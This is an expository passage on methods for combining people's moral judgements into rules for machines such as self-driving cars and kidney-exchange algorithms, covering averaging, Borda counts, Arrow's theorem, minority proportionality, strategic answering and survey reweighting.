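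Averaging replaces the camps with one imaginary voter, who has a single set of weights and sometimes makes random errors. Ana would choose staying 92 percent of the time and Ben 24 percent, which averages to 58 percent. The imaginary voter with their average weights has a gap of 0.35 and chooses staying 64 percent of the time. The model treats the disagreement between Ana and Ben as one person's random error, and overestimates how often they choose staying, on average, by 6 percentage points.

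Treating everyone's rankings as if they came from one noisy voter is reasonable if everyone is trying to judge the same fact. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a related result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose one option is the best, and each voter is twice as likely to rank it first as second, twice as likely to rank it second as third, and so on. Then the Borda winner is the option most likely to be the best. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to people who disagree because their values differ.

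Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a few typical voters might summarise the public better than one. But their theorem would then no longer apply, and the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) argues that the single average can also be unfair to minorities.

### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule is free of drawbacks. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

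- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a consistent collective ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, and not on where they put other options.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

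Every aggregation method must violate one of these conditions or use something other than rankings. Majority voting on every pair doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking, as Condorcet's example of three voters shows. The Borda count violates the third condition, independence from other options.

Noothigattu and colleagues show what this can mean in practice with five options, u, v, w, x and y. Half of the people have one ranking and half have another:

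| | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | x | u | v | y | w |
| Second half | y | w | x | u | v |

If we count one person from each half, x gets 6 points, y 5, u 4, w 3 and v 2, so x wins. Now suppose that u and v turn out to be impossible. Neither was going to win, and nobody has changed their mind. The first half ranks the remaining options x, y, w, and the second half ranks them y, w, x. That gives y 3 points, x 2 and w 1, so y wins.

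The result changes because u and v stood between x and y in the first half's ranking. In that half, x leads y by three points with u and v included, but by only one without them. In the second half, y leads x by two points either way. Putting two options between x and y can be a sign of a strong preference for x, as a defender of the Borda count might argue, but the number of options in between also depends on who drew up the list. If a car switched from x to y because its sensors had ruled out two manoeuvres it would not have chosen anyway, the switch would be hard to defend in court.

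Copeland's rule has the same problem as Borda. It picks the option that beats the most rivals by majority vote, and it also switches from x to y in this example.

Averaging the vectors avoids the problem. An option with the highest score out of five still has the highest score when two of the others are removed. If A scores higher than B under every person's vector, it also scores higher under the average. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that use only rankings, because averaging also uses the sizes of the numbers.

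The drawback is that the numbers have to be on the same scale for everyone. The Thurstone-Mosteller fit sets the scale by assuming that everyone's answers contain the same amount of noise, so a person who answers more consistently gets a vector with larger weights. Suppose Ben chose swerving 99.7 percent of the time rather than 76 percent. His fitted gap would be 2.8 instead of 0.7, and he would outweigh Ana, whose gap is 1.4, so the car would now swerve. Ben's gap may be larger because he cares more than Ana does, or because he follows a simple rule while she thinks hard about each case.

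If some vector correctly predicts every answer a person gave, making it longer always improves the fit, so there is no best vector until the designer imposes a limit. This will happen often with 14 answers and 23 features, so how far a person sways the average may depend partly on that limit.

### Pooling everyone's answers

A simpler method skips the individual vectors and fits one set of scores to everyone's answers, as if a single person had given them all. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a positive score p:

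P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If each option can have any score and every pair comes up equally often, this method ranks the options exactly as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so they also have more actual wins, and counting wins gives the Borda score. A designer who pools the answers is therefore using the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it, and gives up the same one of Arrow's conditions.

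Pooling can also overrule a majority. Suppose 51 people rank the options stay, pavement, swerve, and 49 rank them pavement, swerve, stay. A majority prefers staying to either alternative, but the pavement gets 149 Borda points and staying gets 102, so the pooled model will put the pavement first. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) showed in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that other models of this type can also fail to follow the majority. It is debatable whether this case is a failure, since 49 people rank staying last.

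Pooling is harder to defend when the scores have to be weighted sums of features. Ge and colleagues proved that the standard fit can then rank B above A even though everyone ranks A above B. It can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce it.

One vector of weights can't match all the answers of people who disagree, so the software looks for the compromise with the smallest total error. That compromise can overrule a preference everyone shares. If A and B have almost identical features, their scores will be almost identical whatever the weights are. Ranking them the wrong way round then adds very little error, so the software will do it when that gives a better fit on pairs that are further apart.

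Ge and colleagues, whose main concern is training language models, designed a rule that avoids both failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produces fewer such failures than the standard linear fit.

### The kidney-exchange weights

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) applied pooling to a system already used for life-and-death decisions. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, but two or more sets can tie. If one patient and donor could swap with either of two other pairs, two patients will get kidneys either way, and the algorithm needs some way to choose who misses out.

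The team first asked 100 people which characteristics ought to matter. Age came up 80 times, health behaviours such as drinking 53 times, and other aspects of health 44 times. Having dependants came next, with only 18, and the team left it out. The survey's instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably helped it to first place. The team then used two versions of each characteristic to create eight patient profiles, and 289 other people compared all 28 pairs. That made 8,092 comparisons, which the team pooled in a Bradley-Terry model:

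| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
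| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm still finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that reach that number. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient has type O.

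Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using these scores as measures of value. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the young patient nine times the score. But the 90 percent measures how reliably people prefer the young patient, not how much better they think that choice is. Nearly everyone would give a kidney to a patient who would gain ten years and a month over an otherwise identical patient who would gain ten years. If 99 percent did, the model would give the first patient 99 times the score of the second for one extra month of life.

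If the scores in the table were added up across patients, one young, healthy light drinker would come ahead of four people who differ from that patient only in having had skin cancer, since four times 0.236 is less than 1. Freedman and colleagues had never asked anybody to compare different numbers of patients, and they avoided such trades by using the scores only to break ties.

They also accepted that the weights needn't be proportional to the scores, and tested whether this mattered. They kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with nearly equal weights, from 1 down to 0.993. The simulated exchange matched almost the same proportions of each profile as before.

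That answer works well for a tie-breaker, though the sizes of the weights could still matter in some ties. Under the original scores, saving one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile ranks above saving two with the second profile, by 1.003 to 0.472. Under the nearly equal weights, the order reverses, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations, but they could matter more in an exchange that used the weights to decide how many people to save.

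The lead author, Freedman, made a second criticism in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), pointing out that a single set of scores always favours a light drinker over an otherwise identical heavy drinker, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. Her alternative estimates how preference vectors vary across the population. Each time a patient and donor join the exchange, the algorithm draws a vector at random from that distribution and uses it to value the donor's possible donations. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers rules that always return the same result for the same rankings, and here the result depends partly on chance.

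Freedman evaluated the method by where each recipient's profile ranked under the randomly drawn vector, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median rank across simulations was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. But the new method used those same vectors to choose the recipients, so it was likely to do best on this measure. The comparison can't show whether a patient's chances should depend on whose values the computer happens to draw.

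### Letting each person's model vote

When there are few voters and no emergency, designers can keep everyone's model and hold a vote among the models for each decision, as in the food-donation system. The choice of voting rule matters here too. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for rules that can cope with models that sometimes predict people's rankings wrongly.

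They assumed that a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair multiplies the ranking's probability by φ, a number less than 1. If φ is 0.5, a ranking with one wrong pair is half as likely as the person's true ranking, and one with two wrong pairs is a quarter as likely. Under this assumption, the Borda count is robust. If two options' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

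Kahng and colleagues also proved that rules that always follow consistent majorities are not robust in this way. Suppose, for example, that 55 people rank food pantry A one place above pantry B, while 45 rank B ten places above A. Models confuse neighbours in a ranking more often than options that are far apart. If a model gets a quarter of the neighbouring pairs wrong and none of the distant ones, it will predict about 41 votes for A and 59 for B, reversing the majority. The Borda count puts B ahead with or without these errors, because it takes into account how many places separate the two pantries.

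This is an argument for Borda only if the models' errors are independent. After roughly 100 answers from each person, the food-donation models correctly predicted about 90 percent of comparisons, but the errors in the other 10 percent may have common causes. If many people use thresholds, as some of the kidney interviewees did, and none of the models can represent one, the models will tend to err in the same direction, and adding voters won't correct that. Keswani and colleagues argue more generally that an aggregate can't represent people if the models of the individuals are inaccurate. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes models that participants could inspect and correct before anyone combines them, which would at least give people a chance to spot such errors.

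### Learning from other people's answers

Most Moral Machine visitors answered far fewer than 100 questions. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, filled the gap with hierarchical Bayesian inference, which uses what is known about a group to improve the estimate for each member. They assumed that each person's weights come from a bell curve around the group's average:

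w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_i is person i's preference vector, w_g is the "group norm", and Σ_g describes how the members vary and which weights go together. For example, if people who care a lot about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a visitor's answers about infants give some information about their view of pregnancy. The software estimates the individual preferences, the norm and the variation together. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,287 answers from 99 Danish visitors.

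A simplified calculation with one weight shows what happens to an unusual person. Suppose the group's average extra weight for a child is −0.5, and people typically differ from it by 0.2. One visitor's answers suggest −1.5, but with so few answers the typical error is 0.6. The best estimate moves from the group's average towards the visitor's own figure by this fraction:

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.1

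The estimate is therefore −0.6, even though the answers pointed to −1.5. Most visitors who seem this unusual have just given a few odd answers, so it makes sense to discount their answers somewhat. But a visitor who really holds the unusual view will look much more conventional than they are until they answer more questions.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues used eight of each visitor's answers to predict the other five. The predictions improved as they added more visitors, up to 128. When they fitted a separate model to each visitor, adding visitors made no difference, because one visitor's answers weren't used to predict another's. The hierarchical model also predicted answers better than models that gave everyone the same weights.

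The group norm describes a typical member but is not yet a decision rule. Kim and colleagues leave open how to combine individuals and groups, and suggest the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues as a natural complement. But better individual estimates may not change an average much. If everyone has answered the same number of questions, pulling all their estimates towards the group's average by the same fraction leaves that average unchanged. Better estimates matter more when each person's model is used to cast a separate vote.

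Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, dealt with the shortage of answers by making countries the voters. They fitted one model for each of 197 countries and gave each model one vote, so small countries counted as much as large ones. For comparison, they fitted a single pooled model to 100 answers from every country. The pooled model usually chose the option with the most votes rather than blending the countries' views, doing so in 84 of 100 test decisions.

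Chandak and colleagues had deliberately picked options that the countries disagreed about. When they drew options at random, the countries' preferences were usually very similar, so a voting rule had little disagreement to resolve.

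## Does averaging silence minorities?

The averaging system of Noothigattu and colleagues gives every voter an equal part in the collective vector, but the influence of people with a minority view on the decisions can still be much smaller than their share of the voters. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, by Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton, shows how this happens in a population with two groups.

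Everyone in the majority has one preference vector and everyone in the minority has another. Real groups aren't so uniform, but the simplification makes it possible to work out exactly who wins each dispute. All the vectors have length 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights. If the minority's share of the population is α, the average is:

collective vector = (1 − α) × majority's vector + α × minority's vector

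Only the direction of this vector affects the decisions. Doubling every weight would double every score and leave the ranking as it was.

### From angles to disagreements

Two people whose vectors point the same way rank everything alike, and two people whose vectors point in opposite directions disagree about everything. In between, Feffer and colleagues use a simple formula:

agreement = 1 − angle / 180°

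Two options can be compared by subtracting the features of the second from those of the first. A person prefers the first option if the resulting difference vector points within 90 degrees of their preference vector, and otherwise prefers the second. So for each person, a line at right angles to their preference vector separates the difference vectors for which they prefer the first option from those for which they prefer the second.

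If two people's preference vectors are 60 degrees apart, so are their dividing lines. They disagree only when the difference vector falls in one of the two opposite 60-degree wedges between those lines. The wedges cover 120 of the 360 degrees, so if the difference vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the two people disagree a third of the time. Adding more features doesn't change this, because only the part of the difference vector in the plane of the two preference vectors affects their answers.

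Ana and Ben, from the opening example, have vectors about 25 degrees apart. By this formula they would agree on 86 percent of cases.

### A minority of 30 percent

The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it goes against the majority it must side with the minority. The minority's share of the disputes is therefore a ratio of two angles:

share of disputes won = angle from majority to average / angle from majority to minority

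Suppose 70 percent of people care only about the number of deaths, and 30 percent care only about whether the victims were crossing legally. If we write each group's preferences as a vector of weights on these two factors, the two vectors are at right angles. The average vector puts 0.7 on deaths and 0.3 on legality, which places it 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The average therefore sides with the minority in 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of the cases where the two groups disagree.

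That is only slightly less than its share of the population, but the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, their vectors partly cancel. The average moves only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 12.5 percent of the disputes. At 180 degrees the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's vector. It still points in the majority's direction, so the machine decides every case as the majority would.

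If these two groups held a majority vote on each case, the minority would lose every dispute, whatever the angle between the groups. Averaging lets the minority win some disputes unless the groups are exactly opposed. But it falls short of proportionality, which would give the 30 percent minority its way in at least 30 percent of the disputes.

### Answering strategically

So far we have assumed that both groups answer honestly, but either can win more disputes by misreporting its views. A minority that strongly disagrees with the majority gains by pretending to be more moderate. In the 150-degree case, it could report a vector 115 degrees from the majority's. That would cancel less of the majority's vector and pull the average 25 degrees away from it instead of 19, so the minority would win 17 percent of the disputes instead of 12.5 percent.

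The majority can manipulate the average much more effectively, because it can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants, whatever the minority reports. In the example of deaths and legality, the majority can pretend to prefer sparing people who cross illegally, giving legality a weight of −0.43. The legality weights then cancel, since 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 is about zero, and only deaths count in the collective vector.

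The minority cannot do better here than to report its honest answer. The two reports form a pure equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium.

They also show that a stable pair of reports exists only when the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a 30 percent minority and about 125° for a 45 percent minority. Beyond the limit, one group can always gain by changing its report, so no pair is stable.

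Visitors to the Moral Machine are unlikely to have done any of this. They would have needed to know the size of each group and roughly what the average would be, and most were presumably just playing a game. Strategic answering is more plausible when a few people know that their answers will shape a system they depend on, as with the food donations, or when a company pays a small team to rate a language model's replies.

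Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied that last setting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and showed that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with all the others gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

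Switching to a voting rule such as the Borda count wouldn't solve the problem. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the collective ranking closer to their own true ranking by misreporting it. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) measures closeness by the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in the same order. He proves that no rule can be strategyproof, treat all voters alike and always respect a unanimous preference when there are five or more options and an even number of voters. The same is true with four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

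### Random dictators and medians

Lederer's theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. One of these, called random dictatorship, picks a person at random and uses that person's vector. You have no reason to lie, because your answer matters only if you are picked, and then you want it to be your real view. The 30 percent minority also gets its way 30 percent of the time on average, at any angle.

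The results depend a lot on how often the designers draw. If they draw once for a whole fleet of cars, the minority has a 30 percent chance of deciding every dispute and otherwise decides none. If they draw for each crash, the minority decides close to 30 percent of disputes in the long run, but two identical crashes can end differently by luck alone. Feffer and colleagues mention earlier writers who objected that such a method leaves too much to chance and isn't suitable for momentous decisions.

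Random dictatorship also passes up good compromises. In the earlier example of three camps, the Borda count chose the pavement, which nobody ranked last. A random dictator would choose it only a quarter of the time.

Medians reduce the influence of extreme answers. The coordinate-wise median uses the middle value among all voters for each weight. In the two-group model, voters gain nothing by exaggerating under this rule. But if 70 percent of people give a feature the same weight, that weight is the median, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues note that this is arguably worse than averaging. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, is also the majority's vector in this case, and it isn't strategyproof in general.

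Kleine Buening and colleagues give a more favourable result for medians. They first prove that any fully strategyproof method of training on k people's comparisons can do k times worse than the policy with the highest average benefit. With twenty raters, it could achieve only a twentieth of the possible benefit. They then estimate each person's vector, take the median of each weight, and choose the policy with the highest cautiously estimated value. This leaves only a small incentive to lie, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of people and answers grows. The result needs extra assumptions, including that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others, which a car that can only stay or swerve can't do. The method also doesn't help an outnumbered bloc, because the median still falls among the majority's values.

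### Averaging the angles

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a rule that keeps a single fixed vector and still treats minorities proportionally. The ordinary average is the direction with the smallest total squared straight-line distance to everyone's vectors. Their "angular mean" has the smallest total squared angle instead:

angular mean = the θ that minimises Σ αᵢ × angle(θ, θᵢ)²

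Here θᵢ is the vector of group i and αᵢ is the group's share of the population.

The difference matters most when the groups are nearly opposed. If the collective vector points directly away from the minority's, turning it a few degrees hardly shortens the straight line between their tips, so the minority has little effect on the direction of the ordinary average. The angle between the vectors, however, shrinks by a full degree for every degree of turning.

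When a 70 percent majority and a 30 percent minority are separated by an angle φ, the angular mean lies x degrees from the majority, where x minimises 0.7x² + 0.3(φ − x)². This gives x = 0.3φ, so the minority wins 30 percent of the disputes at every angle.

| Angle between groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins: average | Disputes the minority wins: angular mean | All cases decided the minority's way: average | All cases decided the minority's way: angular mean |
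|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

To get the same result from an ordinary average at 150 degrees, a designer would have to count the 30 percent minority as 42 percent of the population. An average usually can't both weight everyone equally and let every group win its share of the disputes.

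If the groups in the 180-degree case disagree only about whether to favour pedestrians or passengers, the angular mean can point the required 54 degrees away from the majority's vector only by giving weight to some other feature, which neither group thinks matters. That feature then works rather like a coin toss, giving each side its share of wins for reasons that neither would accept.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the angular mean is at most (1 − αᵢ) × 180 degrees from the vector of group i, where αᵢ is that group's share. If it were farther away, a direction on the other side of the group's vector would have a smaller total squared angle, which is impossible because the angular mean minimizes that total. By the agreement formula, a group with a 30 percent share therefore agrees with at least 30 percent of the collective ranking in the long run.

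This guarantee covers all pairs of options, including those nobody disputes, so it is weaker than a guaranteed share of the disputed pairs. As the table shows, the ordinary average also meets it at 90 degrees, because the groups agree on half of the pairs.

### When the cases aren't evenly spread

The proof assumes that difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, which may not be true of real dilemmas. In the deaths and legality example, the angular mean gives deaths a weight of 0.89 and legality 0.45. If every dispute involves one extra death against one extra person crossing illegally, the death will outweigh the illegal crossing and the minority will always lose. If every dispute involves one death against three people crossing illegally, the minority will always win. The minority will win 30 percent of disputes only if the trades vary enough.

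Baharav and colleagues tested the rule on unevenly spread cases and report that it stayed proportional. They also prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within each batch of options, because some batches consist almost entirely of the same trade-off. The problem shrinks as batches grow, which helps a dispatcher choosing from a long list of food pantries. It doesn't help a car with two options, because one side has to lose and could only win in a different crash.

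Rules without fixed weights can represent minorities better. Proportional Sequential Borda puts the Borda winner in first place, reduces each voter's influence according to how much they contributed to that win, and repeats the process for each later place. Each ranking it produces is then guaranteed to match every voter's preferred order on roughly their share of the pairs.

Chandak and colleagues spread influence over a series of decisions instead. Some of their rules give more say to voters who lost earlier decisions. They tried several rules on ballots from American elections, which contain dozens of separate contests. One of the rules distributed satisfaction more equally than choosing the most popular option each time, and average satisfaction hardly fell. But a car using a rule that favours earlier losers would decide whom to hit partly by whose preferences were followed in previous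 crashes.

### The rules on real answers

Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on vectors fitted to real people's answers from three earlier projects. The last column of this table applies the agreement formula to their angles.

| Data | Voters | Average angle between two voters | Angle between the average and the angular mean | Pairs the two rules rank differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 137 | 21° | 0.03° | 0.02% |
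| Food rescue | 19 | 62° | 1.10° | 0.6% |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 57° | 1.18° | 0.7% |

On these data, the choice of mean makes almost no difference. The geometric median, the Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda also gave nearly the same level of proportionality.

The Moral Machine row is much less reassuring than it looks, because its 137 "voters" are countries. Baharav and colleagues pooled all the answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses and fitted one vector per country. If 30 percent of the people in every country shared a minority view, pooling would have mostly hidden it before the comparison began. The 21-degree angle is therefore weak evidence of how much individuals disagree. The country models of Chandak and colleagues have the same limitation.

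The other two rows are better evidence because those voters are individuals who disagree quite a lot. The two means are still only about one degree apart, probably because people's disagreements point in many directions and mostly cancel, whereas the two-group model has a single bloc pulling one way. But the worst-placed kidney participant would agree with only about a third of the collective rankings, whichever mean the designers chose.

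To tell the rules apart, Baharav and colleagues had to increase the disagreement artificially. They kept only two features from each dataset, the pair that made the voters' directions vary most. For the kidney data, these were past drinking and criminal record. The next table shows how much the worst-placed voter agreed with the result, as a multiple of that voter's proportional share. A value below 1 violates proportionality.

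| Two-feature data | Average | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean passes all three tests and the ordinary average fails two. But passing requires little here. One country out of 137 only has to agree with 0.7 percent of the pairs, so a score of 1.9 means that the worst-placed country agreed with 1.4 percent. The guarantee is strong for a large group of people with identical vectors but very weak for a person whose vector is unique. The Borda count, which has no such guarantee, did better than the angular mean on two of the three datasets.

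Which method does better also depends on how the countries are weighted. When Baharav and colleagues gave them random weights instead of equal ones, the ordinary average beat the angular mean on the two-feature Moral Machine data, by 2.4 to 1.5. The angular mean had a clearer advantage when they selected small sets of voters who fell into widely separated clusters. It was designed for that situation, but nobody has yet shown that a real public is divided this way on a question a machine would face.

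### When the minority's view is unjust

Proportionality seems fair for the food donations. Need and driving distance are both reasonable concerns, and it would be unfair if the same people lost every time.

Giving a minority view a proportional share of decisions makes less sense when people are judging what is right. Someone who believes a car must never swerve into a bystander won't be satisfied if it does so 30 percent less often. And if the belief is mistaken, it's hard to see why the machine should act on it in 30 percent of disputes.

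Baharav and colleagues kept two features from the Moral Machine data, the number of large women and the number of male executives among the characters. The disagreement that the angular mean handled evenly was therefore about how much weight to give the lives of these two groups. The German ethics commission would have rejected every position in that disagreement except giving neither feature any weight.

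Averaging can also let a minority's racial bias decide cases, as Bigman and Gray's thought experiment about black and white pedestrians shows. Suppose 90 percent of people give race no weight and 10 percent want the car to favour white pedestrians. The average and the angular mean both then give race a small weight, so when two pedestrians differ only in race, the car spares the white pedestrian every time.

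Here averaging lets a 10 percent minority win all of these cases. The other 90 percent presumably think using race would be wrong, but a weight of zero records them as not caring either way. No choice of average can fix this, because the preference vectors never contained the objection. The designers have to remove race from the features before combining the vectors, which overrules the 10 percent completely.

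Another way to protect minorities is to let them block options instead of giving them a share of the wins. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose that a group should be able to rule out a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and if they all prefer enough of the other options:

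share of options that every member prefers > 1 − group's share of the voters

With 100 possible policies, a united 30 percent minority could block the 29 it likes least, but could not force through any policy of its own.

This rule alone can let through options that hardly anybody supports. In simulations based on the kidney data, typically only 8 percent of voters approved of the least popular option to survive. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version that also requires at least half of the voters to approve, and makes an option easier to block when fewer people approve of it.

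A veto suits a minority that mainly wants to avoid being harmed. It also limits what a prejudiced minority can do, but a united 10 percent could still block the nine policies it hated most out of 100, and those might be the nine that treat people equally.

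## Should answers be reweighted to match the population?

Even a proportional rule gives young men too much influence if they are overrepresented among respondents. The usual fix is to weight answers to match the population, but designers first have to decide which population the machine should serve, such as all the adults in one country.

Here is an invented example. A survey asks 1,000 people whether a car should spare the younger of two victims. Far too many of the respondents are young:

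| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Would spare the younger victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 70% | 35% | 0.5 | 80% |
| 35 and over | 30% | 65% | 2.17 | 30% |

If every answer counts equally, support for sparing the younger victim is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65 percent. If each age group is weighted by its share of the population, support is 0.35 × 80 + 0.65 × 30 = 47.5 percent. From the same answers, a machine that follows the majority would spare the younger victim in the first case and the older one in the second.

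This method is called post-stratification. After the survey, researchers sort the respondents into cells, such as "women aged 25 to 34 with a degree", and multiply each answer by the weight of its cell:

weight of cell c = (N_c / N) / (n_c / n)

Here N_c is the number of people in the population who belong to that cell, N is the population size, n_c is the number of respondents in the cell and n is the sample size. The same weights work with any of the aggregation rules. For the Borda count, designers multiply the points from each ranking by the respondent's weight, and for an average they multiply each preference vector by that weight.

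Weighting breaks anonymity among the respondents, since the result depends on who gave which answer. The purpose is to treat members of the population equally. The older respondents in the example count for more because each represents more people, not because anyone thinks they are wiser.

The price is a less precise result, because much of it now depends on 300 people. A rule of thumb from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people in an unweighted random sample that would be about as precise:

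effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, this is 1,000² / (700 × 0.5² + 300 × 2.17²), or about 630. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 4, so the weighted figure of 47.5 percent could easily come from a population in which a narrow majority favours the younger victim. If the weights are right, designers can be confident that 65 percent is too high, but they can't be sure which side has the majority.

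### Raking and regression

Post-stratification requires the population share of every cell. Sometimes researchers know the totals for each trait, such as how many people are under 35 and how many are men, but not how many are men under 35. Raking adjusts the weights to match one total at a time, and repeats this until all the totals match.

Suppose 35 percent of the population is young and 50 percent is male. In a sample of 100 people, raking would go like this:

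| | Young men | Young women | Older men | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| After matching age | 25 | 10 | 43.3 | 21.7 |
| After matching sex | 18.3 | 15.8 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
| After matching age again | 18.8 | 16.2 | 31.3 | 33.7 |

By the last row, both totals are correct to within a tenth of a percentage point. But the split between young men and young women is partly a guess, because raking keeps the relationship between age and sex found in the sample. If the survey attracted an unusual mixture of people, the shares of these smaller groups can be wrong even when both totals are right.

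Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with a different problem, which is that many cells contain hardly anybody. It first estimates the support in each cell from all the answers:

log-odds of support in a cell = overall level + effect of age + effect of sex + effect of income + effect of education

The software assumes that the effects of the different age bands come from a bell curve, and likewise for income and education. It pulls any effect that rests on few answers towards zero, much as the model of Kim and colleagues pulled unusual visitors towards their group's average. The second step adds up the cells according to their size in the population:

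population estimate = Σ (N_c / N) × estimated support in cell c

If a cell contains two people who both oppose sparing the younger victim, post-stratification takes support in that cell to be zero. The regression also uses data from people in other cells who share the same age, sex, income or education, so its estimate will usually be more sensible. It can also produce an estimate for an empty cell. The formula above would give poor estimates if, for example, education raised support among men but lowered it among women, though researchers with enough data can add terms for such combinations.

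### Reweighting the Moral Machine

The main results of the Moral Machine use no population weights. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues tested how post-stratification would change the results for American visitors who had filled in the optional survey. For the comparison, they used 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012 to 2016.

Awad and colleagues divided people into 300 cells, using six age bands, two sexes, five levels of income and five of education. Only 280 cells contained any visitors. The researchers dropped the other 20, which held less than 4 percent of the people in the census data, and weighted the rest with the cell-weight formula.

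The visitors were younger and more often male than the country's population, but reweighting their answers to match it changed the results little. The five strongest preferences stayed in the same order and moved only slightly. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was the one clear exception, and it was already weak before reweighting.

A little arithmetic explains why such a skewed sample can give nearly the same result as a balanced one. With two groups, weighting changes the average by:

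change = (group's share of population − group's share of sample) × difference between the groups

In the invented example this is −0.35 × 50, or −17.5 percentage points, because the young and the old disagreed so much. On the Moral Machine, men were about 6 percentage points less likely than women to spare female characters, so reducing men's share from 70 to 50 percent would raise the share of choices that spare female characters by only about 1.2 points.

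This is decent evidence that the excess of young men didn't produce the main American results. It doesn't cover the other 129 countries in the analysis, and Awad and colleagues say it can't show what a representative sample would have answered.

### Asking a representative sample

Bigman and Gray put similar dilemmas to American and British participants, recruited to match each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. When participants were forced to choose between two groups of victims, the results were close to those of the Moral Machine.

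Bigman and Gray's sample didn't match the population perfectly. They had trouble finding older people and loosened their age targets after a few days, so they ended up with 328 Americans over 58 instead of 467. They then excluded 647 of roughly 3,000 participants for failing attention checks, which may have upset the balance further.

Even so, adding the option of equal treatment changed the answers far more than changing the respondents did, so the website's unusual mix of visitors probably doesn't explain its overall results.

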